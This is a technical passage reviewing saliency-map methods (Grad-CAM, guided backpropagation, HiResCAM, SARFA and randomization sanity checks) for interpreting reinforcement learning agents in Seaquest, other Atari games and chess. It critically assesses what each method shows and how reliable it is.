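Grad-CAM maps were often inverted, with a bright background and dark objects, especially in the higher layers and in less well-trained agents. The Pong maps that marked almost everything except the ball look like the same effect. The Grad-CAM formula can produce inverted maps when the feature maps that respond to objects get negative weights. The total can then be negative at the objects and positive elsewhere, which leaves only the background bright. An inverted map is therefore no evidence that an agent is calculating trajectories or looking for safe places.

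Weitkamp and colleagues studied a Seaquest agent that never learned to surface. Its Grad-CAM maps showed no strong highlight on the oxygen bar just before it ran out of air, so the researchers suggest that it may never have connected the bar with the end of the game. Rosynski and colleagues' results weaken this interpretation, because they found that Grad-CAM did not show the bar even when guided backpropagation did. The two studies used different agents and mostly different layers, so the earlier agent may still have ignored the bar, but its Grad-CAM maps are weak evidence either way.

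Rosynski and colleagues also mapped the dueling networks' value and advantage streams separately. In the simpler dueling agent, plain gradients marked the oxygen bar more strongly in the value stream and the submarine more strongly in the advantage stream, although both maps were noisy. In the best agent, guided backpropagation showed the collected divers more clearly in the value stream at a moment when the submarine had all six aboard. Like the horizon in Enduro, the oxygen bar and the collected divers could affect the state value without affecting the next move.

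The brightness of a Grad-CAM map is a poor measure of the size of an effect. In the A3C agents without an LSTM, the actor's plain gradients were too small to see, and Rosynski and colleagues multiplied them by 250 in Breakout to make them visible. Yet the Seaquest actor's Grad-CAM maps clearly marked the fish and the submarine, and they hardly differed from the critic's. Researchers usually rescale each Grad-CAM map to run from 0 to 1 (Draelos and Carin, 2020, *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*). If Rosynski and colleagues did the same, a tiny gradient would produce as bright a map as a large one.

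Their most convincing use of gradient maps was to find programming errors. An early version of the agent with attention scored over 3,000 points despite faults in the network, so the score alone would not have revealed the errors. Guided backpropagation showed strong but chaotic gradients in the value stream, which led them to a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in how the two streams were merged. The map gave them reason to suspect a fault in the network itself, which they could check in the code.

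### An agent that stayed at one depth

Rosynski and colleagues also describe two Seaquest agents, a dueling network and an A3C agent, that stayed at one depth and shot left or right at whatever appeared. Guided backpropagation strongly highlighted fish near that depth but barely marked those at other depths. They conclude that a high score can hide a narrow habit. If the fish swam along different paths, they argue, such an agent would probably do worse than a lower-scoring agent that swims towards its targets.

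Anyone watching the game can see that the submarine stays at one depth. The map also suggests that the agent ignores fish elsewhere, since they appear faint. But they may be faint because the submarine shoots left and right, so a fish at another depth is neither a target nor an immediate danger. A more versatile agent's map might look much the same at that moment, then change when the submarine moved. Placing the submarine at another depth, or sending fish along new paths, would help separate the two explanations. Rosynski and colleagues report neither test, so their prediction about new paths is plausible but unconfirmed.

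### The search for the targeted fish

The guided backpropagation maps may show which fish the network responds to, but Rosynski and colleagues wanted to know which fish mattered for the action. They expected Grad-CAM or G1Grad-CAM to emphasize a fish more when the agent swam away from it or chased it. They saw no such relationship in the frames they examined.

This null result comes from looking at images. They did not measure how bright the pursued fish was compared with the others, so they could have missed a small but consistent difference. They varied the game, the agent, the method, the layer and the stream, but report no comparison of maps for two different actions on the same screen, which would be the most direct test of whether a method is action-discriminative.

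It is also unclear which fish the map should have marked. A person watching may think the submarine is fleeing from the nearest fish when it is heading for a diver. An experimenter could find out by removing one fish at a time and checking whether the agent still prefers the same action. Without this test, the experimenter can't tell whether a map that marks all the fish equally has failed to single out the one that matters, or is right because the agent's action depended on several fish or on none.

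The ranking of the six methods has a related problem. Rosynski and colleagues rate guided backpropagation best largely because it marked the most features, and they reject an earlier finding, from work on image classifiers, that it works much like an edge detector. But a method that marks everything a person considers important may be marking features the network doesn't use. Draelos and Carin make this argument about classifiers. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, an accurate map marks the tracks, and it will get a low score from anyone who grades maps by how well they cover the train.

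Their crowd experiment shows that a map's appearance can be misleading. Workers compared Grad-CAM maps with maps from HiResCAM, a method that provably shows which parts of the picture the classifier used. For most classes, the workers judged the Grad-CAM maps to be more focused on the object.

Rosynski and colleagues' claims about oxygen also need testing. They say the dueling agent that never surfaced realised that the oxygen bar was related to the end of the game, but they report no test of this, such as refilling the bar on the screen and checking whether the value estimate rises.

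The best agent did surface, and its maps also marked the empty oxygen bar. Rosynski and colleagues say the bar was the reason it surfaced, although they took the same marking in the other agent as recognition without action. Since the maps marked the bar in both agents, the difference between the two readings comes from watching what the submarine did.

### Why two fish can get the same highlight

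Rosynski and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM averages over all the feature maps, which could make the difference between ordinary and decisive features very small. They propose modifying guided backpropagation to produce a separate map for each action.

The formulas suggest a more specific explanation, which they do not give. Each weight α_k belongs to a whole feature map and not to a place on the screen. The highlight at a given place depends only on the activations there and on weights that are the same everywhere. Two fish that produce the same activations must therefore get the same highlight, even if one is about to hit the submarine and the other is harmless. Choosing a different action changes the weights, but this brightens or dims both fish together. For any two places p and q,

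|L_p − L_q| ≤ Σ_k |α_k| × |A^k_p − A^k_q|,

so fish that look nearly alike to the layer get nearly equal highlights, unless the weights are very large.

Suppose a feature map has only four places and responds only to fish. One place contains a fish in the line of fire, another contains a fish outside it, and the other two are empty water.

| | Fish in the line of fire | Other fish | Each patch of empty water |
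|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient of Q(fire) | 8 | −4 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient × activation | 8 | −4 | 0 |

The average of the four gradients is 1, so Grad-CAM gives both fish a highlight of 1, although one raises the value of firing and the other lowers it. If the second gradient were −12 instead of −4, the average would be −1 and the ReLU would set both highlights to 0. The map would be blank, even though the fish in the line of fire would still raise the value of firing as much as before.

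The choice of layer probably makes this worse. In the first convolutional layer, each activation depends on only a small patch of the screen. It can reflect a fish's shape, and its direction of movement if the layer takes in several frames, but usually not where the submarine is. Activations in deeper layers cover larger areas and could differ depending on whether a fish is near the submarine. Selvaraju and colleagues expected Grad-CAM to work best in these deeper layers, but Rosynski and colleagues found that maps from them were less precise and more often inverted.

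Averaging may also be why Grad-CAM missed the oxygen bar. A fish can matter almost anywhere on the screen, but the bar matters in only one place, so even a strong effect there adds little to an average over the whole grid.

The final ReLU causes a separate problem because it removes features that lower the value of the action being explained. Suppose moving up is worth 11 and moving left is worth 10, and then a shark appears above the submarine and lowers these values to 2 and 8. The agent now goes left because of the shark, even though the shark made going left worth less. If the gradients have the same signs as these changes, the Grad-CAM map for "left" will leave out the shark. The part of the value that all actions share can therefore hide the reason for an action.

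Selvaraju and colleagues offer a partial remedy called counterfactual explanations. They reverse the sign of the gradients before averaging, so the map marks regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the chosen class. Such a map for the action "up" could show the shark above the submarine. But the method would still give each feature map only one weight, so a harmless shark elsewhere on the screen could look just as important.

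### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin found the averaging problem in image classifiers and designed HiResCAM to avoid it. Their method multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

H_ij = Σ_k (∂y/∂A^k_ij) × A^k_ij.

In the example with four places, this gives the last row of the table, where the two fish differ in both size and sign.

If a network has a single fully connected layer after the last convolutional layer, each entry of the HiResCAM map is guaranteed to equal what its place contributed to the score y. In such a network, y is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and the gradient at each place is the weight of that activation. The entries of the map therefore add up to y minus the constant. In chest scans, HiResCAM showed that a network had used the lungs to predict two lung abnormalities, while Grad-CAM gave the false impression that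 the network had used the heart and the body wall.

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps for one common type of classifier, which averages each feature map over the whole picture before its final layer. The gradient is then the same everywhere in a feature map, so Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it. This design suits classifiers because an object's label doesn't depend on where it is in the picture. But for an agent that has to dodge sharks, a shark's effect on an action's value should depend on its position. Grad-CAM therefore becomes less reliable as position matters more.

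However, the guarantee does not apply to most Atari agents. A standard DQN has two fully connected layers after its convolutional layers instead of one, and the best agent in Rosynski and colleagues' paper also has a memory component. Draelos and Carin say that neither method is guaranteed to mark only relevant places in networks with several fully connected layers, and they know of no gradient method that is guaranteed to do so for every network. In these agents, HiResCAM still keeps the gradient at one fish separate from the gradient at another, but a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, not large ones such as removing a fish.

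HiResCAM can also compare two actions if the researcher sets y to the difference between their values and keeps the negative numbers. The shark lowered the value of moving up by 9 and the value of moving left by 2, so it raised Q(left) − Q(up) by 7. If the gradients follow these changes, the shark will appear on the map as a reason to go left. Draelos and Carin tested HiResCAM on photographs and chest scans, not on game agents, so their results don't establish that it would find the right fish in Seaquest.

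## Perturbation maps that isolate the chosen action

A researcher can test what an agent would do if a fish disappeared from the screen by erasing the fish and running the network again. Perturbation maps repeat this test for each part of the screen. They need only the agent's inputs and outputs, so they also work on agents without usable gradients, such as the chess program Stockfish. The hard part is turning the output changes into a score for the chosen action, because erasing almost anything changes some output.

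### Blurring patches and masking objects

Greydanus and colleagues blur one small patch at a time. Let I be the current frame, A a blurred copy of it, and M a mask that is highest at one pixel and fades with distance from it. The altered frame, calculated pixel by pixel, is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M.

They preferred a blur to a solid patch because a patch adds edges and colours of its own. A grey square, for instance, might make a classifier more confident that an image shows an elephant. A blur over the ball in Pong mainly makes the ball's position less certain.

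If z_a is the logit of action a, the patch gets one score for the actor and one for the critic:

S_π = ½ Σ_a [z_a(I) − z_a(I′)]²

S_V = ½ [V(I) − V(I′)]².

Greydanus and colleagues compute these scores at every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 by 80 frame, which takes 256 blurs, and then enlarge the result to the size of the screen. Neither score is specific to one action. S_π adds up the squared changes in all the logits, so the map is the same whichever action the reader wants to explain. Squaring also removes the sign, so a patch that made the agent more likely to fire looks the same as one that made it less likely.

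Greydanus and colleagues blur only the current frame, although their agents also have a memory. In Pong, the map of a strong agent showed almost nothing except the agent's own paddle as the ball approached. They explain that the ball and the opponent move so predictably that the agent hardly needs to look at them in each frame. If so, the agent may still depend on where the ball was a few frames ago, and a dim ball on the map does not mean the agent ignores it.

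Other researchers erase whole objects. Li, Sycara and Iyer introduced the idea, called object saliency, in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, developed it further. They find the objects by sliding a small picture of each one across the screen and looking for matches. They then paint over one object with the background colour and measure the change in the value of the chosen action:

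w = Q(s,a) − Q(s_o,a),

where s_o is the state without the object. This score has a sign. A positive w marks an object that adds to the action's value, which they call a "good" object, and a negative w marks a "bad" one. Readers need to check the sign convention, because Sundar (2018), in *Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, subtracts the other way round.

A "good" object may not be a reason for the action. In one of Sundar's examples from Ms. Pac-Man, the agent turns left. The map marks pellets above and to the left as supporting this move, but it also marks a row of pellets below and to the right. Sundar suggests that this row is on another route the agent could take soon. The row may instead add to the value of every move, since the agent can go back for those pellets whichever way it turns first. The score can't separate the two explanations because it is calculated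 from only one action value.

### The white queen and the black pawn

Puri and colleagues use a chess position to show the problem. Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen. The move works because a white knight on a4 protects the bishop. White's own queen stands on d1 and has no part in the tactic.

Removing the white queen makes White's position much worse whatever White plays, so V drops, and so do the values of all White's moves, including the bishop move. The critic's score and the object saliency score are therefore both high for the queen. These scores reflect the queen's general value and don't explain why the bishop went to b6.

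A black pawn on c6 causes a different error. Removing this pawn makes another bishop move, to b4, more attractive but doesn't change the value of moving to b6. Object saliency correctly gives the pawn a score near zero because it uses only the chosen move's value. S_π includes every move, so it wrongly marks the pawn.

### How SARFA scores a feature

Puri and colleagues designed SARFA to ignore both pieces. It can use any perturbation. In chess they remove a piece, and in Atari games they use the same blur as Greydanus and colleagues. Let s′ be the altered state and â the action to explain. SARFA first turns the action values into shares with a softmax:

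P(s,â) = exp(Q(s,â)) / Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)).

The drop in the chosen action's share is

Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â).

A change that all the action values share cancels in the softmax, so if removing the white queen lowers the value of every move by about the same amount, Δp is close to zero. Puri and colleagues call this property specificity.

Δp alone doesn't deal with the pawn. When the pawn disappears and the move to b4 improves, the share of the move to b6 falls, so Δp is positive. SARFA therefore also measures how much the other actions change relative to one another. It leaves out â and computes new shares for the remaining actions:

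P_rem(s,a) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ_{b≠â} exp(Q(s,b)).

It then compares these shares before and after the change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D = Σ_{a≠â} P_rem(s′,a) log [P_rem(s′,a) / P_rem(s,a)].

D is zero if the other actions keep the same shares, and it grows as they shift. SARFA converts it into a number between 0 and 1,

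K = 1 / (1 + D),

and the final score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

The harmonic mean of two positive numbers is never more than twice the smaller one, so a feature needs both a high Δp and a high K to score highly. Removing the knight on a4 ruins the move to b6 in particular, which gives a large Δp. Removing the pawn mostly changes the other moves, which lowers K.

In games like chess, removing a piece also changes which moves are legal. SARFA compares only the moves that are legal both before and after the removal.

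### The oxygen bar again

In the oxygen example, with oxygen at 0.2 and a fish directly ahead, agent X fires and agent Y surfaces. The table compares the scores for two changes, refilling the oxygen to 1 and removing the fish. The scores in the middle row are calculated by applying the formula for S_π to the action values.

| Score | Oxygen, agent X | Oxygen, agent Y | Fish, agent X | Fish, agent Y |
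|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object saliency, w | −16 | −11.2 | 2 | 0 |
| Squared change over all actions | 256 | 190.7 | 2 | 2 |
| SARFA | 0 | 0.90 | 0.36 | −0.27 |

Both older scores give oxygen more weight in X than in Y, even though X never surfaces. SARFA correctly gives it more weight in Y. Refilling the tank raises both of X's action values by 16, so firing keeps its share of 0.95 and Δp is 0. In Y, the share of surfacing falls from 0.86 to 0.05, so Δp is about 0.81 and the SARFA score is about 0.90. In this case, the refill would make Y switch to firing.

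Removing the fish lowers the share of firing in X from 0.95 to 0.73, so the fish gets a score of 0.36. But X would still fire, because it always does. The score tracks how strongly the agent prefers an action, and that preference can weaken considerably without changing the choice.

The score can also be low when covering an object changes the agent's action. Suppose all seventeen other actions in Seaquest are worth 0.04 less than the best one, which was the average gap between the top two actions in Wang and colleagues' agent. The softmax then gives the best action a share of 0.058. If covering an object lowers this action's value by 0.1 and leaves the others alone, the agent switches to another action, but Δp is only about 0.005 and the score about 0.01. Multiplying every reward by a constant would change these scores without changing what the agent does. SARFA scores are therefore more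 useful for ranking features within one map than for comparing agents or games.

The −0.27 for the fish in Y comes from a negative Δp, because Y would prefer surfacing even more strongly without the fish. Puri and colleagues define scores as lying between 0 and 1, and a map limited to that range would leave the fish dark, even though the fish weakens Y's preference for surfacing. The formula is also undefined when Δp equals −K, because the denominator is then zero.

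### When a threat rules out the alternative

X and Y have only two actions, which leaves just one besides the chosen action, so D is always 0 and K is always 1. The shark in the earlier example made the agent go left by lowering the value of moving up from 11 to 2 and the value of moving left from 10 to 8. If up and left are the only actions, K is 1 and SARFA gives the shark a score of 0.84, whereas a Grad-CAM map could leave the shark out.

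If the agent has a third action, moving down, which is worth 6 with or without the shark, then Δp is 0.61. That would give a score of 0.76 if K were still 1. But the shark changes the value of moving up relative to moving down, so D is about 3.95 and K falls to 0.20. The score drops to 0.30, even though the shark is still the only reason the agent goes left.

K lowers the score of anything that mainly affects the alternatives, including a threat that rules one out. In the chess position, the black pawn makes the move to b4 less attractive, so it might be part of the answer to "Why b6 and not b4?" Puri and colleagues ask a narrower question, about what makes the chosen move work. This question suits chess tactics, but it is less suited to an agent that dodges sharks, since such an agent often has to choose a direction because the others are dangerous.

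### A hundred chess puzzles

To test SARFA, Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles that each have a single correct move. Three experts with ratings above 2200 marked the pieces important for this move, and a piece counted as important if at least two experts marked it. Puri and colleagues released the annotations as the *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020).

They then varied the score above which a piece counts as highlighted, and counted the important and unimportant pieces each method highlighted at each threshold. The area under the resulting curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. SARFA reached 0.92 and beat both older scores. The harmonic mean also beat Δp alone, K alone, and other ways of combining them. The area was still 0.92 after the researchers removed from each puzzle one random piece that the experts had not marked.

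Huber and colleagues object that this test measures agreement with people rather than fidelity to the agent. The objection is sound, but it matters less for Stockfish than for most agents. Stockfish searches ahead, so its estimate of a move largely reflects what the move would lead to. If a tactic depends on a knight, Stockfish's value for the move should drop when the knight is removed. For an agent this strong, a map of what affects its choice is close to a map of what matters in the position, which experts judge well. The same can't be assumed for a weak Seaquest agent, which may overlook things an expert would mark.

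Puri and colleagues also made SARFA maps for the three best moves in one chess position. Rosynski and colleagues did not report a comparison like this, between different actions in the same state, for Seaquest. The map for a queen move to d4 marked a pawn on g7, which the queen would protect from there. The maps for the other two moves did not mark this pawn. An action-discriminative method should produce this kind of difference, although one position is not much evidence.

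Another map shows that a move's value can depend on pieces that come into play later. Stockfish sacrifices its queen by capturing on h7, and the map marks the queen, a rook and a bishop. Black's king has to take the queen, and the rook then gives checkmate on h5 while the bishop covers the king's escape square.

For Atari games, Puri and colleagues show only example frames from Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders. Apart from the puzzles and a study of how the maps help chess players, they judge the maps by how focused the maps look.

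### Uncovering the screen a few pixels at a time

Huber and colleagues tested SARFA on Atari agents without asking people what should be important. They trained DQNs on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and made maps for 1,000 states of each game. Their insertion test starts with a completely hidden screen and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image, in the order given by the map. After each step, they record the network's output for the action the map explains. If the map ranks the pixels well, the output rises early and the area under its curve is large.

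They ran this test separately for the state value and the choice of action. For the state value, they used the action's Q-value divided by its Q-value on the original screen. For the choice of action, they used an estimate of the advantage, which is the action's Q-value minus the plain average Q-value over all actions. They tried both making the hidden pixels black and replacing them with random noise.

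The main alternative to SARFA was Occlusion Sensitivity, which covers small squares of the screen and measures the drop in the chosen action's Q-value. It is essentially object saliency with squares instead of objects. The table gives the average areas for black pixels, with randomly generated maps as a baseline. The numbers can be compared within the same game and output, but not between the two outputs.

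| Game | Advantage: SARFA | Advantage: Occlusion | Advantage: random map | Q-value: SARFA | Q-value: Occlusion | Q-value: random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1.70 | 1.23 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 3.08 | 0.53 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 1.53 | 5.65 | 0.51 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 1.01 | 0.56 |
| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 1.97 | 3.16 | 2.13 |

In all four games, SARFA did better than Occlusion Sensitivity on the advantage and worse on the Q-value. This is what one would expect if SARFA removes the part of the value that all actions share. Blurring with the formula of Greydanus and colleagues scored only 0.15 on the advantage in Ms. Pac-Man. Only a version of LIME beat SARFA on the advantage, and only in Breakout, where it scored 0.71. LIME divides the screen into regions, deletes many combinations of them, and fits a simple model to the results.

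The maps also support this reading. The other methods often marked the score display in Ms. Pac-Man, but Huber and colleagues found no SARFA map that did. The score shows how well the game is going, but not which way to turn. In Seaquest, a method that behaved the same way would leave out the oxygen bar whenever it affected only the state value.

These results depend heavily on the black pixels. When Huber and colleagues hid the screen with random noise instead, all the methods did poorly on the advantage. Random maps scored higher than every method in Frostbite and Space Invaders, and in Ms. Pac-Man SARFA scored −0.74 against −0.22 for random maps. The researchers had made these SARFA maps by covering patches with black. When they blurred the patches instead, SARFA's score in the noise test rose to 1.12 in Ms. Pac-Man and was higher than that of random maps in all four games, but its score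 in the black test fell from 1.70 to 0.23.

So we may learn little about one kind of perturbation from a map made with another. Black patches are the easiest to interpret because most of the background in these games is black, so painting over a ghost effectively deletes it. Noise produces screens the agents have never seen, and the agents sometimes valued a completely hidden screen more highly than the real one. Huber and colleagues conclude that SARFA with black patches shows specifically which objects' presence was relevant to the choice of action in Ms. Pac-Man.

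They also tuned the methods with this same test, trying 4,918 combinations of settings on ten states. The scores therefore show how well each method can do when tuned for the test, whereas most researchers adjust their maps by eye.

Sundar had earlier run the reverse test, deleting the most highlighted areas first, over one episode of Ms. Pac-Man. Object saliency performed best and Grad-CAM worst. Huber and colleagues avoided deletion because it is too similar to how perturbation maps work. This similarity probably favoured object saliency in Sundar's test.

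The preprint and journal versions of Huber and colleagues' paper give different formulas for SARFA. The preprint's appendix sets K equal to the divergence D, omitting the step that turns a large D into a small K. This would reverse the method's purpose. The shark in the example with three actions would score 1.06, which is outside the intended range, and a feature that affected only the chosen action would score 0. The journal version gives K = 1/(1 + D), as Puri and colleagues do, but swaps the two sets of shares inside the divergence, which changes the shark's score from 0.30 to 0.27. The main results are identical in both versions, so the preprint's formula is probably a misprint and not what the researchers ran.

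### What a high score leaves open

SARFA, the method of Puri and colleagues, changes one feature at a time. If two knights both protect the bishop, removing either one leaves the bishop safe, so neither knight gets any credit. Beechey and colleagues avoid this problem by using Shapley values, which they calculate by hiding features in every possible combination. SARFA also only removes things, so its maps can't show that an empty square mattered, or that the agent went up because the water above was clear.

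Even a single feature's score can depend on how the feature is changed. With oxygen at 0.2 and a fish ahead, refilling Y's tank gives the oxygen bar a score of 0.90. Emptying the tank strengthens Y's preference for surfacing, and the score is −0.21. Blurring would instead make the bar unclear, and Y's response would depend on how its network processes a bar unlike any it saw in training.

Each score also applies to only one state, and Puri and colleagues acknowledge that such maps offer no direct insight into an agent's general behaviour.

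A bright fish on the map also doesn't show whether the agent is chasing it or fleeing from it. If one submarine turns towards a fish to shoot it and another swims away, removing the fish may make either action less likely, which would make the fish bright on both maps. The submarine's direction is only partial evidence, because it may be heading for a diver. If it is avoiding the fish, it should turn round when the fish appears on the other side.

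## Whether the map depends on what was learned

Training changes an agent's weights, the numbers that determine how its network turns a screen into action values or probabilities. A map that shows something the agent has learned must change when a researcher replaces those weights with random numbers, and it must differ from a map made before training. A map that stays the same may still mark every fish on the screen, but it would mark them just as well for an agent that had never played.

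### Replacing the weights layer by layer

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this condition into a test for image classifiers. They replaced the weights of a trained network's output layer with random ones, made a new map of the same picture, and measured how closely it resembled the original map. They repeated this for each layer below, in order, until nothing the network had learned was left. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs.

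Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change in any of the networks. By one measure of visual similarity, though, the Grad-CAM maps for Inception v3 also stayed close to the originals, so the choice of measure can affect whether a method passes.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of handwritten digits and trained networks until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can't have learned what a 0 looks like, but its guided backpropagation map for an image of a 0 still marked most of the digit.

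A third group of methods, including integrated gradients, multiplies the gradient by the image or does something similar. Their maps of a bird still showed its outline after several blocks of weights had been randomized, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the originals. A person looking at the outline would probably not notice anything wrong.

A network with random weights can produce a sensible-looking map because objects have edges. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that slides one small filter over the image, applies a ReLU, and adds up the results. In a one-dimensional version, the image is a row of water with a fish in the middle, and the filter's weights are −2, 1 and 2, which are unrelated to fish.

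| | Water | Water | Water | Fish | Fish | Fish | Water | Water | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter output before the ReLU | 1 | 1 | 9 | 13 | 5 | −3 | −7 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient of the total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

The ReLU switches the filter off in two places, both at the right-hand edge of the fish. The gradient is 1 everywhere except around that edge, so the map highlights the fish without any training. In Seaquest, the oxygen bar is a rectangle with sharp edges on a plain background, so a network with random weights might well highlight it too.

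### Is guided backpropagation an edge detector?

Rosynski and colleagues say that this verdict on guided backpropagation does not seem to hold for reinforcement learning agents. The obvious test is to randomize a Seaquest agent's weights and see whether the fish and the oxygen bar disappear from the map, but the experiments they list include no randomized or untrained network.

Their best evidence that guided maps depend on training comes from the two agents that stayed at one depth. In those agents' maps, fish near that depth were bright and fish elsewhere were faint. A fish has much the same edges wherever it swims, so a pure edge detector would mark all the fish about equally. Random weights could also make some parts of the screen brighter than others, but the bright part would be unlikely to match the depth the agent had learned to keep. However, they judged the match by eye.

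They also noticed that the contrast between positive and negative gradients was stronger in better-trained agents. This is compatible with the results for classifiers, because Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to the same range before comparing them. A guided map could grow stronger during training and still mark the same things. We could then infer something about learning from the map's strength, but not from the presence of a fish or an oxygen bar on it.

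Rosynski and colleagues' explanation for the contrast comes close to the claim they reject. They compare the pattern of gradients to a Laplace filter, a standard edge detector with a positive centre and negative surroundings, and suggest that training produces a similar filter for whole features instead of edges. The two filters would be hard to tell apart on a screen of flat, single-coloured shapes.

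The small size of Atari networks probably does not exempt them from the problem either. Guided backpropagation also failed the test in a digit classifier with two convolutional layers and one large hidden layer, which is fairly similar to a DQN. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) still calls guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM "essentially edge detectors".

This weakens the evidence about the Seaquest agent that never surfaced. The agent's guided map highlighted the oxygen bar, and Rosynski and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent recognised the bar. Plain gradients, which pass the randomization test, also highlighted the bar in the agent's value stream, but that map was noisy. It is therefore plausible that the agent recognised the bar, but the guided map adds little evidence for this until someone repeats it with random weights.

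### The same test on Atari agents

Huber and colleagues ran the randomization test on agents, but for perturbation maps rather than guided backpropagation. They used the DQNs from their insertion test, again with 1,000 states per game, and randomized the two fully connected layers and then the three convolutional ones. After each step, they compared the new map with the original agent's map. To catch maps that differed from the original only in sign, they also compared an inverted version of the new map with the original and kept the higher similarity.

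Most of the methods passed, including SARFA and Occlusion Sensitivity. LIME did badly on one of the three similarity measures, probably because it divides a given screen into the same regions whatever the weights are, and this measure responds to the borders between regions.

The clear exception was the blurring score of Greydanus and colleagues. Its maps hardly changed when Huber and colleagues randomized the output layer. That layer gives each action its own weights, so a map that doesn't depend on it can't show why the agent fires instead of surfacing.

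They then tried to find the cause. Covering the patches with black instead of blurring them made little difference. But when they kept the blur and measured only the change in the chosen action's value, the maps became far more sensitive to the output layer. They concluded that the original score, which sums the squared changes in all outputs, measures general disturbance rather than a change in the action chosen.

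A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has two units in its last hidden layer and two actions. Covering a fish lowers the first unit by 1, and covering the oxygen bar lowers the second by 2. The trained output weights from these units are 1 and 2 for surfacing, and 2 and −1 for firing. The random weights that replace them are −2 and 1 for surfacing, and 1 and 2 for firing.

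| Score | Fish, trained | Bar, trained | Fish, random | Bar, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared changes, both actions | 2.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Drop in the value of surfacing | 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Drop in the value of firing | 2 | −2 | 1 | 4 |

The first row is identical before and after, although the new weights have scrambled the agent's preferences. The match is exact because of the weights used here, and would not be exact in a real network. But randomizing the output layer never changes how much a patch disturbs the hidden layer below it, and summing squares over many actions tends to reproduce the size of that disturbance whatever the output weights are.

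### The agent saved after 325 episodes

Maps made during training offer another way to check whether a map depends on what was learned, since an early version of an agent has learned less than a late one. Rosynski and colleagues saved a copy of their best Seaquest agent after 325 episodes, or about 250,000 steps. It had chosen 75% of its actions at random to explore. The finished agent had trained for over 5,300 episodes.

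The early agent's maps were already readable. G1Grad-CAM, Rosynski and colleagues' variant of Grad-CAM with guided gradients, marked the fish, the submarine and the display of remaining lives. Learning became visible in the rewards only after about 1,500 episodes, which took two days. The researchers therefore recommend such maps as an early check, up to five times faster than waiting for the rewards to rise. They also say that the agent was beginning to understand that the marked features influence its decisions, even though it still played randomly.

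Without a map from the same network at step zero, we cannot tell how much of this the agent had learned. A random filter can pick out a fish, as in the row of pixels above, and G1Grad-CAM uses the guided gradients that failed the test on classifiers. G1Grad-CAM also showed nothing visible for the finished agent, which makes the interpretation harder still. If readable maps meant that the agent recognised the fish, the agent would seem to have stopped recognising them as it got better at the game.

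Rewards can also lag behind learning, because an agent that makes most of its moves at random will score badly even if its network has learned something. Rosynski and colleagues don't report how the early agent played without the random moves. It may well have learned to recognise fish by then, since 250,000 steps is a fair amount of training. Whether or not it had, the early map could be useful as a check for programming errors, because a blank or chaotic map would suggest a fault. But a readable map might show only that the network is connected properly.

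### Untrained agents and human gaze

Greydanus and colleagues did include untrained networks. They saved agents for Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders every ten million frames of training, up to 40 million, and made saliency maps for all of them using frames from games the fully trained agents had played. In Breakout, the early maps were unfocused, and the actor's later maps focused on the ball and paddle. In Space Invaders, half-trained agents' maps marked the shield in front of the ship, while later maps marked individual targets.

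"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" suggests that the half-trained Space Invaders agents were firing upwards without aiming and that later ones had learned to aim. This claim about behaviour could be checked by counting how many shots hit something at each stage of training, but the paper reports no such count. The frames also came from the trained agents' games, so the early agents might seldom have reached these situations themselves.

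Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) quantified a similar comparison in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. They trained agents on six Atari games with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method, and compared the agents' saliency maps with where expert players looked. The players had played almost frame by frame, which gave them time to look carefully. A separate network, trained on the players' eye movements, predicted where a person would look on 100 screens from each game. Guo and colleagues averaged the maps of five agents per game and computed the correlation between the averaged maps and the predicted gaze.

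The correlation with human gaze was 0.320 for trained agents and 0.170 for untrained networks. More than half of the resemblance was therefore present before training, because untrained networks respond to conspicuous things on the screen, and people often look at those too. This makes a map made before training seem even more necessary for the Seaquest agent saved after 325 episodes.

The resemblance rose with the agents' game scores during training, with an average correlation of 0.813. Guo and colleagues also compared the maps with two models of what stands out on the screen. The correlation with game score was 0.404 for resemblance to a model of motion and −0.258 for resemblance to a model of conspicuous colours, orientations and brightness, so not every measure of the maps would have followed the score equally well. Still, two quantities that both rise during training will correlate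 even if neither affects the other. The maps also used the squared score that Huber and colleagues found insensitive to the output layer, so the change during training may lie mostly in what the network detects and not in how it chooses actions.

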